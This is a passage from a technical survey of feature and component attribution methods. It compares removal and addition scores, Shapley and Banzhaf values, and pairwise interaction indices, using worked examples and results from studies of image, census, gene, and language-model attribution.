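For a general inclusion probability p, a formula in Marichal and Mathonet gives m(S) the weight pˢ⁻¹. Subtracting the addition score from the removal score leaves

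removal score − addition score = sum of m(S) over every S that contains i and at least one other element

The results of the two tests for an element i therefore differ by exactly the total of its interactions. The Shapley and Banzhaf values each give only a single sum: m(i), what i produces alone, plus a fraction of each interaction. An element that added 2/3 to every coalition would have the same Shapley value as A but no interactions.

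The gap between the tests is also a sum, so it can hide interactions too. B's gap is zero because the dividends of its two interactions, 1 and −1, cancel.

Explained variance with independent inputs avoids this problem. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) gives formulas for an input's total and first-order Sobol' indices. The difference between the two indices is the sum of the variance components that the input shares with others. These components are never negative, so the difference is zero only if the input has no interactions. When fair coins switch the elements of the running example on and off, the difference for B is 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, the same as for A.

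### Cancellation

In an exclusive-or system, the behaviour occurs when exactly one of two elements is present. Two switches that control the same staircase light work this way.

| Elements present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A, B | 0 |

The dividends are m(A) = m(B) = 1 and m(AB) = −2. Each element has an addition score of 1, a removal score of −1, and Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0. The two elements determine the output, yet both averages give them the same score as an element that has no effect. Reporting the addition and removal scores would reveal the problem.

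Effects can also cancel without an exact reversal of this kind. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for eleven people that one person cannot do alone. A group of s ≥ 2 people produces s − p·s(s − 1)/2, where p is the loss from friction between each pair. If p = 0.2, five people produce 3, but the full team produces 11 − 11 = 0. The Shapley values are equal by symmetry and add up to the full team's output, so each is 0. Yet every team of two to ten people produces something. Each person's Banzhaf value is about 0.009.

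### Dilution

Averaging can also spread an effect so thinly that each element looks unimportant, as in the AND and OR of ten elements. The table compares these two systems with an additive one in which v also rises from 0 to 1.

| System | Addition score | Removal score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each element adds 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |
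| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

The Shapley value cannot distinguish any of the three. The Banzhaf value separates only the additive system from the other two.

In the AND, only the full set has a nonzero dividend, and the ten elements share it. In the OR, every nonempty group has a dividend, which is +1 if the group has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. Each element has a dividend of 1 on its own, and the dividends of its 511 interactions with other elements add up to −1.

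Dilution affects how elements rank as well as the sizes of their scores. Suppose 100 redundant elements form an OR worth 1, and another element always adds 0.05. Each redundant element has a Shapley value of 0.01, so the other element ranks first. A researcher who discarded everything below 0.02 would remove the whole group and lose nearly all of the behaviour.

### Why no additive score can match every subset

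An explanation that gives each element one number, plus a constant for the empty system, has n + 1 adjustable values. To match v everywhere, it must satisfy 2ⁿ equations, one for each coalition, which is possible only if every coalition of two or more elements has a dividend of zero.

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the consequences with a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, which the explanation weights 1, 1 and 2. From these weights, a doctor would expect a patient with only the first two positive results to need 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and the explanation weights each result 1.5. Each set of weights adds up to the recommended dose for its own patient, but neither predicts the dose for the other.

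Zhang and colleagues prove that for some models no interpretable formula can be exact on every subset of features. This follows almost directly from their definitions, because a formula that was exact on every subset would be the same function as the model, so it cannot be interpretable unless the model already is. They suggest that researchers accept and measure some *interpretation error*, the typical distance between the explanation and the model over the inputs of interest.

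A familiar version of this measure is R², the share of the variation in v across coalitions that the model accounts for. It applies to the additive model fitted with equal weights on all coalitions, whose coefficients are the Banzhaf values. In the OR of two elements, the best fit misses each of the four coalitions by 1/4, so the squared errors add up to 1/4. The squared distances of v from its mean add up to 3/4, so R² is 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3.

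A coding that Marichal and Mathonet use makes R² easy to calculate. They write +1 for an element that is present and −1 for one that is absent. Over all coalitions the coded elements are uncorrelated, so each accounts for its own share of the variance, equal to the square of half its Banzhaf value. It follows that

R² = (sum of the squared Banzhaf values) / (4 × the variance of v over all coalitions)

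| System | Sum of squared Banzhaf values | 4 × variance of v | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B or C | 11/16 | 15/16 | 11/15 |
| OR or AND of two elements | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| OR or AND of ten elements | 0.00004 | 0.0039 | 0.01 |
| exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Additive scores therefore miss 4/15 (about 27%) of the variation in the running example, and 99% in an AND or OR of ten elements.

R² measures how much the scores leave out, but not what kind of interaction is missing, and it is the same for a system and its dual. It also depends on giving every coalition equal weight. In the AND of ten elements, v is 0 for 1,023 of the 1,024 coalitions, so an additive model that predicts almost 0 everywhere has a small average error. But v is 1 for the full system, the only coalition that produces the behaviour, and checking the error there separately would show how far off the model is.

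### A dispute about irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that exact Shapley values can mislead even when used only to rank features. They study classifiers with binary features and output, and define v(S) as the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take every combination of values equally often. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, where a set is sufficient if its features' values guarantee the prediction.

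One of their classifiers outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. The value of x₁ therefore determines whether the output equals x₂ or x₃.

For the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. All three features are relevant, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 because its effects on the average output cancel. Fixing x₁ raises that average by 1/4 if only x₂ is already fixed, lowers it by 1/4 if only x₃ is already fixed, and has no effect otherwise.

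For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 1/8. Once x₁ is fixed at 1, the output does not depend on x₃, but while x₁ is unknown, fixing x₃ at 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. The two tests also disagree about x₃, which has an addition score of 1/4 and a removal score of 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 functions of four such features. For 61.72% of the functions, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. The problem affected a smaller share of individual predictions, at most about 10%, since they recorded 105,184 cases among about 1.05 million combinations of function and input.

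In one of the worst cases, the output is always 1 when the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1 for five of the eight settings of the other three features. For an input where the first feature is 0, the other three alone guarantee an output of 1, so the first feature is irrelevant. It still scores −0.172, while each of the others scores 0.120.

They also built decision trees from six small datasets. The share of inputs for which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one varied from 3.1% to 59.4%.

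Two years later, Huang and Marques-Silva, now with Létoffé, argued in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) that the problem is the value function, not Shapley values themselves. They illustrate the failure with a tree that predicts 1 whenever its first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it predicts −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. For an input where both features are 1, the values are as follows.

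| Features fixed | Average prediction | Does the set guarantee the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | no |
| first | 1 | yes |
| second | 5/4 | no |
| both | 1 | yes |

When v is the average prediction, the first feature contributes +1/4 if it is added before the second and −1/4 if it is added after it, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature's Shapley value is 1/4, even though the first alone guarantees the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues instead use a value function that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, which gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

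They prove that, with this value function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Fixing more features can never remove a guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so all its contributions are zero. This value function can take more computation. It also ignores partial evidence, so a feature that raises the probability of the prediction from 10% to 99% gets no credit for doing so.

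The reply is convincing about x₃, which scored above zero because the average output depends on it. It is less complete about x₁, whose score of 0 came from averaging contributions with opposite signs. A researcher can sometimes choose a v that rules out negative contributions, but attention heads that lower the right answer's score do have negative effects. Such a v does not recover interactions either. In the running example, v takes only the values 0 and 1 and has no negative contributions, but its Shapley values still match those of its dual.

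### Scores for pairs

To recover interactions, a researcher can score pairs as well as single elements. In the presence of a coalition T, the interaction of i and j is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is how much i's marginal contribution changes when j is already there. It is positive if the two elements need each other, as in AND, and negative if they can replace each other, as in OR. When T is empty, it is the pair's dividend.

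Tsai and colleagues describe two standard averages of this quantity, which they credit to Grabisch and Roubens. The *Shapley interaction index* gives each size of T the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every T the same weight. With three elements, the two indices are equal for pairs, because T is either empty or contains only the third element, and both indices weight these two cases equally.

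| Pair | Interaction without the third element | Interaction with it | Average | Average in the dual system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| B, C | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |

The score for B and C is the change in B's Shapley value when C goes from never available to always available. If C is never available, B and A form an AND, and B's value is 1/2. If C is always available, B's value is 0, so the score is −1/2.

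All three signs are reversed in the dual system, so the pair scores distinguish two systems that have the same single-element scores. In general, exchanging removal and addition reverses the sign of every interaction in groups of even size, such as pairs, and leaves the scores of single elements and larger groups of odd size unchanged. Ruess states that the interaction index for groups of inputs stays the same when the unexplained variance replaces the explained variance, which is the same exchange. This is correct for groups of odd size, including single inputs, but the sign changes for pairs.

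The Shapley interactions also divide the conflict between the two tests among an element's partners. In the Shapley interaction of a pair, the dividend of a larger group S has a weight of 1/(s − 1). Since i belongs to s − 1 pairs within S, adding up those pairs counts m(S) exactly once. Therefore

removal score − addition score = sum of the Shapley interactions between i and each other element

For A, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For B, it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The +1/2 arises because B needs A, and the −1/2 because C can replace B. B looked like an element without interactions because these two cancel, leaving a gap of zero.

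Scoring a pair by the average change in v when both elements join together hides their interaction if every coalition has equal weight. Marichal and Mathonet show that a group's score then depends only on the interactions of its odd-sized subsets. For a pair, it is just the sum of the two Banzhaf values, as 2-efficiency requires. They find that even a complete list of such scores, one for every group, contains only half of the information in v. With most other inclusion probabilities, the list determines v up to a constant.

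### Dividing the total among elements and pairs

The Shapley interaction index scores single elements by their ordinary Shapley values. These already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so including the pair scores generally makes the total differ from that amount. Two other indices restore efficiency by dividing v(N) − v(∅) among all groups up to a chosen size, called the *maximum order*.

The *Shapley–Taylor index* gives each group below the maximum order only its own dividend. It divides the dividend of each group above the maximum order equally among that group's subgroups of the maximum order. With a maximum order of two, each single element receives its addition score, and the index assigns the rest to pairs.

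*Faith-Shap* extends the least-squares approach by fitting a model with a coefficient for every element and every pair. It uses the same kernel as the Shapley value, so the fit is exact for the empty coalition and the full set. Tsai and colleagues, who proposed it, prove that it is the only index from a weighted fit of this kind that satisfies the group versions of linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null player axiom. The Shapley–Taylor index also satisfies all four, so the uniqueness depends on requiring a least-squares fit. *Faith-Banzhaf* gives every coalition equal weight instead.

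In the running example, the five indices give these scores.

| | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B, and likewise C | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| A with B, and A with C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B with C | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Total** | **3/2** | **7/4** | **1** | **1** | **5/4** |

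All five agree on the signs of the pairs. But the scores for single elements no longer mean what they did. Faith-Shap gives A, B and C 1/6 each, although the behaviour cannot occur without A. A's importance now appears in its two positive pair scores, so a reader looking only at the first two rows would conclude that the three elements are equally important.

The indices differ in which coalitions T they emphasise. As with single elements, one can include each other element with probability p, calculate the pair's expected interaction, and average over p. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of p equally, and the Banzhaf index uses only p = ½. With a maximum order of two, the Shapley–Taylor index weights p by 2(1 − p), which is largest for nearly empty coalitions, and Faith-Shap weights it by 6p(1 − p), which is largest for half-full ones.

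This matters when small coalitions behave differently from the rest. In the eleven-person task, Tsai and colleagues expect a good index to give each person about 1 and each pair about −p, since each person adds one unit and each pair loses p through friction. For p = 0.1, the indices give the following scores.

| Index | Score of each person | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
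| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 |

The Shapley interaction is zero because of another cancellation. Two people have an interaction of 1.9 when nobody else is present, because neither can do the task alone. Their interaction is −1.1 when one other person is present and −0.1 for each of the eight larger group sizes, so the average over the ten sizes is (1.9 − 1.1 − 0.8)/10 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each individual a score of zero, because one person alone produces nothing. The 55 pairs therefore share the whole output of 5.5 and get positive scores, even though the interaction is negative whenever anyone else is present.

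In another example, eleven members of a family consider running wind turbines, and each extra turbine costs less to build than the one before. The family already owns one turbine, so a member who takes part alone has no building cost. Because of that exception, pairs of members score −0.12 under the Shapley interaction index and −0.29 under the Shapley–Taylor index. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give them positive scores of 0.07 and 0.09, which match the savings from building together.

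The examples favour Faith-Shap partly because Tsai and colleagues want a summary of typical groups. A reader who wanted to know what happens when the first two people join would learn more from the dividend of 1.9, which none of the five indices gives.

Tsai and colleagues also used Faith-Shap to explain a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative from their first two sentences. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. In a review that called one feature of a film its "only good element", "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was −0.375. The interactions show that the model treated each pair of words as a phrase, which separate scores would have obscured. The researchers selected these examples as interesting, so the examples do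 not show how common such large interactions are.

### What pairs still hide

In the running example with equal weights, adding pairwise terms raises R² from 11/15 to 14/15. The remaining 1/15 comes from the interaction of all three elements.

Pairwise scores can also fail completely, as single scores do for exclusive-or. Suppose that the behaviour occurs when an odd number of three elements is present. Any two of them have an interaction of −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, so every pair scores 0 under both the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. The Shapley value of each element is 1/3. An additive system in which each element contributes 1/3 has the same Shapley values and pairwise scores, and Faith-Shap with a maximum order of two cannot distinguish the two systems either. Their removal scores differ, since each element scores 1 here and 1/3 in the additive system.

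Scoring groups of every size would recover v completely, but it would take 2ⁿ scores, as many as v has entries. The explanation can be shorter if only a few interactions matter, which is called *sparsity*.

Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm called Harmonica, which relies on sparsity. They measure the model's output on random coalitions and fit a polynomial with a term for each group on a list chosen in advance. The list can include single elements, pairs and a few larger groups that a person could still understand. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero. On film reviews and photographs, methods built on this algorithm reduced interpretation error by a factor of up to 31.8 compared with other explanation methods. Some of these methods fit several local explanations instead of one, which may account for part of the improvement.

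Whether a system is sparse depends on how the researcher represents it. An AND of ten elements has one nonzero dividend, while an OR of ten has 1,023. Harmonica codes present as +1 and absent as −1, so a system that responds when an odd number of elements are present needs only one term besides the constant, however many elements it has. In this coding, AND and OR of ten elements each have 1,024 nonzero coefficients, all tiny except the constant in OR. A method that keeps only large coefficients could therefore miss a large group of backups entirely.

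A researcher who suspects a particular group can avoid this search by treating the group as one element. Gong and colleagues did this when they removed the name movers in GPT-2 small together with their backups. Removing both did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which is a negative interaction, as in OR. The test needed only a few coalitions, but the researchers had to know which heads to put in each group.

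## How much do the scores differ on the inputs of trained models?

The small systems in the earlier sections were designed to make the scores disagree, so they don't show how often trained models behave like them. In an early systematic comparison in 2020, Covert and colleagues tested 80 methods, including the 68 new ones mentioned earlier, on census records, handwritten digits and gene measurements from breast tumours. On each dataset they combined five or six removal methods with five summaries: the removal score, the addition score, the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and RISE's mean over the coalitions that include a feature.

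### Census records

The census model uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Covert and colleagues used 30 methods to explain its predictions for 256 people and measured the average distance between the explanations. The Shapley values were relatively close to the Banzhaf values, and about equally close to the removal and addition scores. RISE was far from all four, as expected for a score that is not an average of marginal contributions.

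Covert and colleagues also show the explanations for one person, whose income did not exceed the threshold. The addition scores, Banzhaf values and Shapley values looked alike, but the removal scores looked different. They suggest that the cause may be saturation, meaning that once most features are present, the prediction is close to its final value and adding or removing one feature barely changes it. A saturated model behaves like a mild form of OR, so the removal score understates what each feature can do.

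The explanations also depended on the removal method. Replacing absent features with fixed defaults, or with values drawn uniformly from their range, gave very different explanations from the other four methods.

### Insertion and deletion on handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a 14-layer neural network that recognises them. Covert and colleagues explained the loss, so a pixel gets a high score if it helps the network recognise the right digit. One of their removal methods sets pixels to zero, the background colour. Another uses a surrogate, the separately trained model that imitates the original from partial inputs.

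In one image of a 4, the empty space at the top should matter because it distinguishes the digit from a 9. With the surrogate, the Shapley picture highlighted this space and looked most like the addition picture. The removal picture was mostly noise because removing any one pixel had almost no effect.

To compare the methods by more than appearance, they used two tests that start by ranking the pixels by score:

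- *Deletion* removes the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the loss rises quickly, which shows that the top pixels are necessary as a set.
- *Insertion* removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so the top pixels stay longest. If the ranking is good, the loss stays low, which shows that the top pixels are sufficient as a set.

Each test averages the loss over all its steps. For each k, insertion measures v(S) and deletion measures v(N \ S), where S is the set of the k highest-ranked pixels. The table gives the averages for 100 digits. The surrogate simulates absent pixels in both the explanations and the tests.

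| Summary | Insertion loss (lower is better) | Deletion loss (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 0.044 | 0.426 |
| Addition score | 0.016 | 1.059 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.032 | 1.716 |
| Shapley value | 0.014 | 3.151 |

The Shapley value did best on both tests. On insertion it was only slightly ahead of the addition score, but on deletion, where a higher loss is better, its loss was three times the addition score's and seven times the removal score's.

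The removal score did worst on both, even though deletion is a test of necessity. Deletion removes sets of pixels, while the removal score measures the effect of removing one pixel at a time, so a ranking by removal scores can miss a group of pixels that can substitute for one another.

The figure of 0.864 is weak evidence against the Banzhaf value itself. RISE and the Banzhaf value rank pixels identically if both are computed exactly and each pixel is present half the time. These tests use only the ranking, yet RISE's deletion loss was twice as high as the Banzhaf value's. Covert and colleagues estimated the scores from random samples of coalitions, so sampling error may account for much of the gap.

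### When a single coalition did better

The Shapley value did not always win. The next table keeps the surrogate in the tests but changes how the explanations simulate absence.

| Absent pixels in the explanation | Test | Removal score | Addition score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to zero | insertion (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.100 |
| set to zero | deletion (higher is better) | 0.403 | 0.638 | 0.466 |
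| drawn uniformly | insertion (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.038 |
| drawn uniformly | deletion (higher is better) | 0.807 | 0.200 | 0.720 |

In three of the four rows, a score that uses one marginal contribution per pixel beat the average over all the marginal contributions. In the first two rows, the removal score did best on the sufficiency test and the addition score did best on the necessity test, so what each score measures doesn't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that these explanations and the tests used different value functions, and averaging more entries of one value function doesn't necessarily help to predict another. When the explanations instead took the absent pixels from real images, the Shapley value beat both single-coalition scores on both tests.

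### Tests that favour their own removal method

Covert and colleagues also ran the tests with absent pixels set to zero. The choice decided which Shapley explanation looked better.

| Absence in the Shapley explanation | Absence in the test | Insertion loss (lower is better) | Deletion loss (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | zeros | 0.134 | 10.286 |
| surrogate | zeros | 0.347 | 4.443 |
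| zeros | surrogate | 0.100 | 0.466 |
| surrogate | surrogate | 0.014 | 3.151 |

In each test, the explanation that used the same removal method as the test performed better. A researcher who reports only one test could therefore make either explanation look like the better one.

A third version of the tests used a new network trained to recognise digits with pixels missing. This network differed from both removal methods, but its results were close to those of the surrogate test. The Shapley value with surrogate removal had a deletion loss of 3.728, against 1.189 for the addition score. The addition score did slightly better on insertion, at 0.011 against 0.015.

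Coalition size introduces a similar bias. Covert and colleagues attribute the Shapley value's success to the tests, which check sets of every size, just as the Shapley value gives every size the same weight. In their third experiment, they used data from 510 patients to rank 100 genes by how much each helped to identify the subtype of a breast tumour, and then trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes. The Shapley value with surrogate removal did best overall and RISE was comparable. The addition score did poorly, although a test restricted to small sets might be expected to favour it. They suggest that this is because it ignores interactions. It also gives high scores to several genes that carry the same information, which wastes places in a short list.

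On the gene data, the Shapley explanations were relatively similar to the removal and Banzhaf explanations, while the addition scores differed most. In the digit example, the Shapley picture most resembled the addition picture. So whether Shapley is closer to removal or addition depends on the dataset.

### Why correlation drives removal scores towards zero

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, analyse two common versions of the removal score. One retrains the model without a feature, and the other redraws the feature from its distribution given all the others and halves the resulting increase in error. They prove that for squared error and an ideal model, both equal the total Sobol' index described earlier, which is the variance in the prediction that remains when every other feature is known. If the other features determine a feature exactly, no variance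 remains and its score is zero, however strongly the prediction depends on that feature.

Their simplest example is the regression

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

in which X₁ and X₂ are always equal. Both removal scores are zero, whatever the coefficients β₁ and β₂. In another example X₁ is the square of X₂, and X₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If only X₁ affects Y, both scores are again zero. X₁ scores zero because X₂ determines it, and X₂ scores zero because it has no effect once X₁ is known.

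Real features are usually correlated but not exact copies of each other. Suppose the output is a hidden signal, and each of n features measures it with independent noise of the same variance as the signal. If everything is normally distributed, k features together explain k/(k + 1) of the output's variance. Each feature's scores, as shares of that variance, are as follows.

| Number of features | Addition score | Removal score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
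|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The removal score is 1/[n(n + 1)], so it shrinks roughly with the square of the number of features, n. The Shapley value is 1/(n + 1), because it divides a nearly constant total among the features. The Banzhaf value approaches four times the removal score as n grows, because a typical subset contains about half of the other features, which already explain most of the variance. In a large group of correlated features, the Banzhaf value is therefore much closer to the removal score than to the addition score.

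Du and colleagues argue that a removal score of zero suits feature selection, where a hospital deciding whether to buy a second test should learn that it repeats the first. But the score misleads someone who wants to know which features carry the signal. For that purpose, they convert the features into independent hidden variables, score those, and transfer the scores back. When X₁ and X₂ are identical, each receives the whole explained variance, whereas the Shapley value would split it between them. The scores depend on the chosen conversion, and Du and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a feature indispensable.

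They also cite work showing that Shapley-based scores can have the same problem when there are many features. In the last row of the table, each of the 100 features has a Shapley value of about 1%, although any one of them alone explains half the variance.

### Coalitions that no real input resembles

The main objection to averaging is that most coalitions correspond to inputs that never appeared in the model's training. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. About 99.7% of a pixel's Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 350 to 433 pixels, which are images with roughly half their pixels missing at random. The Shapley value gives these sizes only about 11% of its weight, but it also includes nearly blank images. The network was trained on complete digits, and nothing in that training determines what it should output for such incomplete images, so an average over them may describe behaviour that never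 occurs in use.

The removal score, which uses nearly complete inputs, is less exposed to this problem than the addition score.

The earlier loan model outputs the income band (+1 for high, −1 for low) and ignores the tax band, which always matches it. A second model shows how misleading the scores can become. It outputs

income band + 10 × (income band − tax band)

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so the two models always agree. We now explain the output for a high-income applicant by replacing absent bands with those of a random applicant.

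| Features present | v for the first model | v for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income band | 1 | 11 |
| tax band | 0 | −10 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the second model, all four scores give the income band 11 and the tax band −10. Both numbers come from applicants who cannot exist. The removal score has this problem too, because with only two features, replacing one is enough to make them contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic inputs among the common failure modes of attribution, along with deliberate manipulation that changes the explanation arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction.

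Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are for. An auditor who wants to know what the code computes would want to find the extra term, since it could matter if the two bands ever stopped matching. But the scores would be useless to someone asking why this applicant got this result.

#### Conditional sampling

One reply is to fill in absent features only with values that fit the ones present. Both loan models then become the OR system described earlier. The scores no longer depend on impossible applicants, but the unused tax band again gets half the credit. This sampling is also difficult because the researcher must use a finite dataset to estimate the distribution of every set of missing features given every set of known ones.

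#### Surrogates

With a surrogate model, the researcher doesn't need to estimate those distributions. The researcher hides random features of each training input and trains the surrogate to reproduce the original model's output for the complete input. Because the surrogate receives only the visible features, it minimizes squared error by predicting the average output over inputs that share them, which is the conditional average the researcher wanted.

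The choice of which features to hide must not depend on the input, or the pattern of hidden features will itself reveal information. Hiding each feature by a coin flip would leave about half the features visible in almost every input, so Covert and colleagues first chose the number of visible features, with every number equally likely, and then chose which ones to show.

The surrogate can be checked on the census data, where 12 features form only 4,096 subsets and training a separate model for each is feasible. On average, the surrogate's explanations were closest to those from the separate models, but they occasionally contained large errors. With 784 pixels there are too many subsets for this check, and the surrogate has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. Its predictions for partial inputs also don't show whether the original model would behave strangely when given half an image.

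#### Training with missing inputs

Researchers can instead train the model on inputs with random features missing, so that coalitions resemble its training data. The model needs a separate signal for "missing", since zero may be a real value. This works for a model that has yet to be trained. An existing model would have to be retrained, and the explanation would then describe the new model rather than the original.

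### Words and passages in language models

The objection about unrealistic inputs has less force when the elements are passages that a search engine retrieved for a language model. A prompt with three of six passages is an ordinary prompt, because the search could have returned only those three. The objection is stronger for individual words, because removing half the words from a sentence rarely leaves a normal sentence. In the experiments of *SPEX* (2025), KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gives more weight to prompts with very few or nearly all of the inputs masked. The Banzhaf estimator samples all subsets uniformly, so for a long text it mostly uses versions with about half the inputs masked.

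Redundancy is common among retrieved passages. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's answer back to the texts behind it, gives an example in which a model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie" based on two texts among many irrelevant ones. If one text says that Bob is taller than Charlie, another says that Alice is taller than Bob, and the search also returned a copy of the second, the answer needs the first text and at least one of the two copies. This has the same structure as the running example, so the removal and addition scores are the same for the copies as for the irrelevant texts, but the averages differ.

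*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds partial or near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages and measures whether credit is split among the copies or stays on one representative. It counts concentration as the better result. The Shapley value cannot concentrate credit on one of several exact copies, because symmetry requires them to have equal scores. Equal scores are a disadvantage for a reader who wants a short list of sources, but publishers who expect payment for their text want equal passages to be treated equally.

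Two papers compare removal scores with Shapley values on passages. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages to keep, also tried using removal scores instead. It found them reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate and less robust. *MaxShapley* (2025) scored the sources behind a generated answer with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Its method splits the answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from the ratings. On every dataset, these scores agreed with both the full Shapley values and the known relevant sources better than removal scores did. The agreement with the known relevant sources is more informative, because agreement with the full Shapley values is not evidence that those values are right.

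Removal scores are still used. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate them for all passages.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking words on 100 inputs to Tev1-0.8B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Its two main measures correspond to necessity and sufficiency. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those words remain, so a lower sufficiency score is better. LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of KernelSHAP consistently did better than the removal score on both. In one comparison on the log-odds scale, comprehensiveness was 4.80 for LIME, 4.71 for KernelSHAP and 4.14 for the removal score. The removal score also did worse on a test of necessity for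 the digits, by a much larger margin.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, a difficulty the older experiments did not have. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini to diagnose patients from lists of their symptoms. Each symptom was an element, and v was the similarity in meaning between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full one. They compared the Shapley value with the removal score and with a *sliding window*, which calculates Shapley values within each run of three neighbouring symptoms while all the others stay present.

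If the model generates a new answer every time the calculation needs v(S), the same coalition can have two different values. Terms that should cancel then don't, so the Shapley values may not add up to v(N) − v(∅), as efficiency requires. Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency but hides the model's randomness from the user.

Naudot and colleagues used the version without storage as their reference. The version with storage resembled it most steadily as the number of symptoms varied. These two differ only through randomness, so their similarity indicates how much agreement one could expect from any method. The removal score fluctuated notably, and the sliding window was in between. One flaw of the window is that its scores depend on the order of the elements. In the running example, a window of two gives A a score of 1, B ¼ and C ½, although B and C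 are interchangeable.

*Compositional RL* (2026) compares all three scores, using as elements four language models that answer questions together. Four elements form only 16 coalitions, so the values can be computed exactly. Across four datasets and four ways of collaborating, the removal score correlated at 0.61 with the Banzhaf value and 0.66 with the Shapley value. The paper concludes that the removal score tracks both, but a correlation of 0.66 means that a straight-line fit to the removal scores accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the Shapley values. The removal scores were also lower in nearly every case, as one would expect if the models can partly replace each other.

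## What does averaging show about model components and training data?

Model components and training examples are often redundant, so removing one may change little even if the system depends on what it does. Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. In a lesion study, they damage or switch off part of a brain and measure the change in performance, which gives that part a removal score. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) observed in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that most such studies in biology had altered one element at a time, often with little effect.

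### Lesions in brains and small networks

One remedy is to damage several regions together in many combinations. Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, in which the intact regions are the coalition and the subject's performance is v. They demonstrated it on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. If either of two regions can do a job, damaging one leaves performance unchanged, but damaging both lowers it. The Shapley value uses both kinds of experiment.

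Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can lesion any combination of parts and then restore them. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a small network that played an arcade game, first one neuron or connection at a time and then in combinations. The single lesions gave biased estimates, and the combined lesions revealed contributions that the single ones missed.

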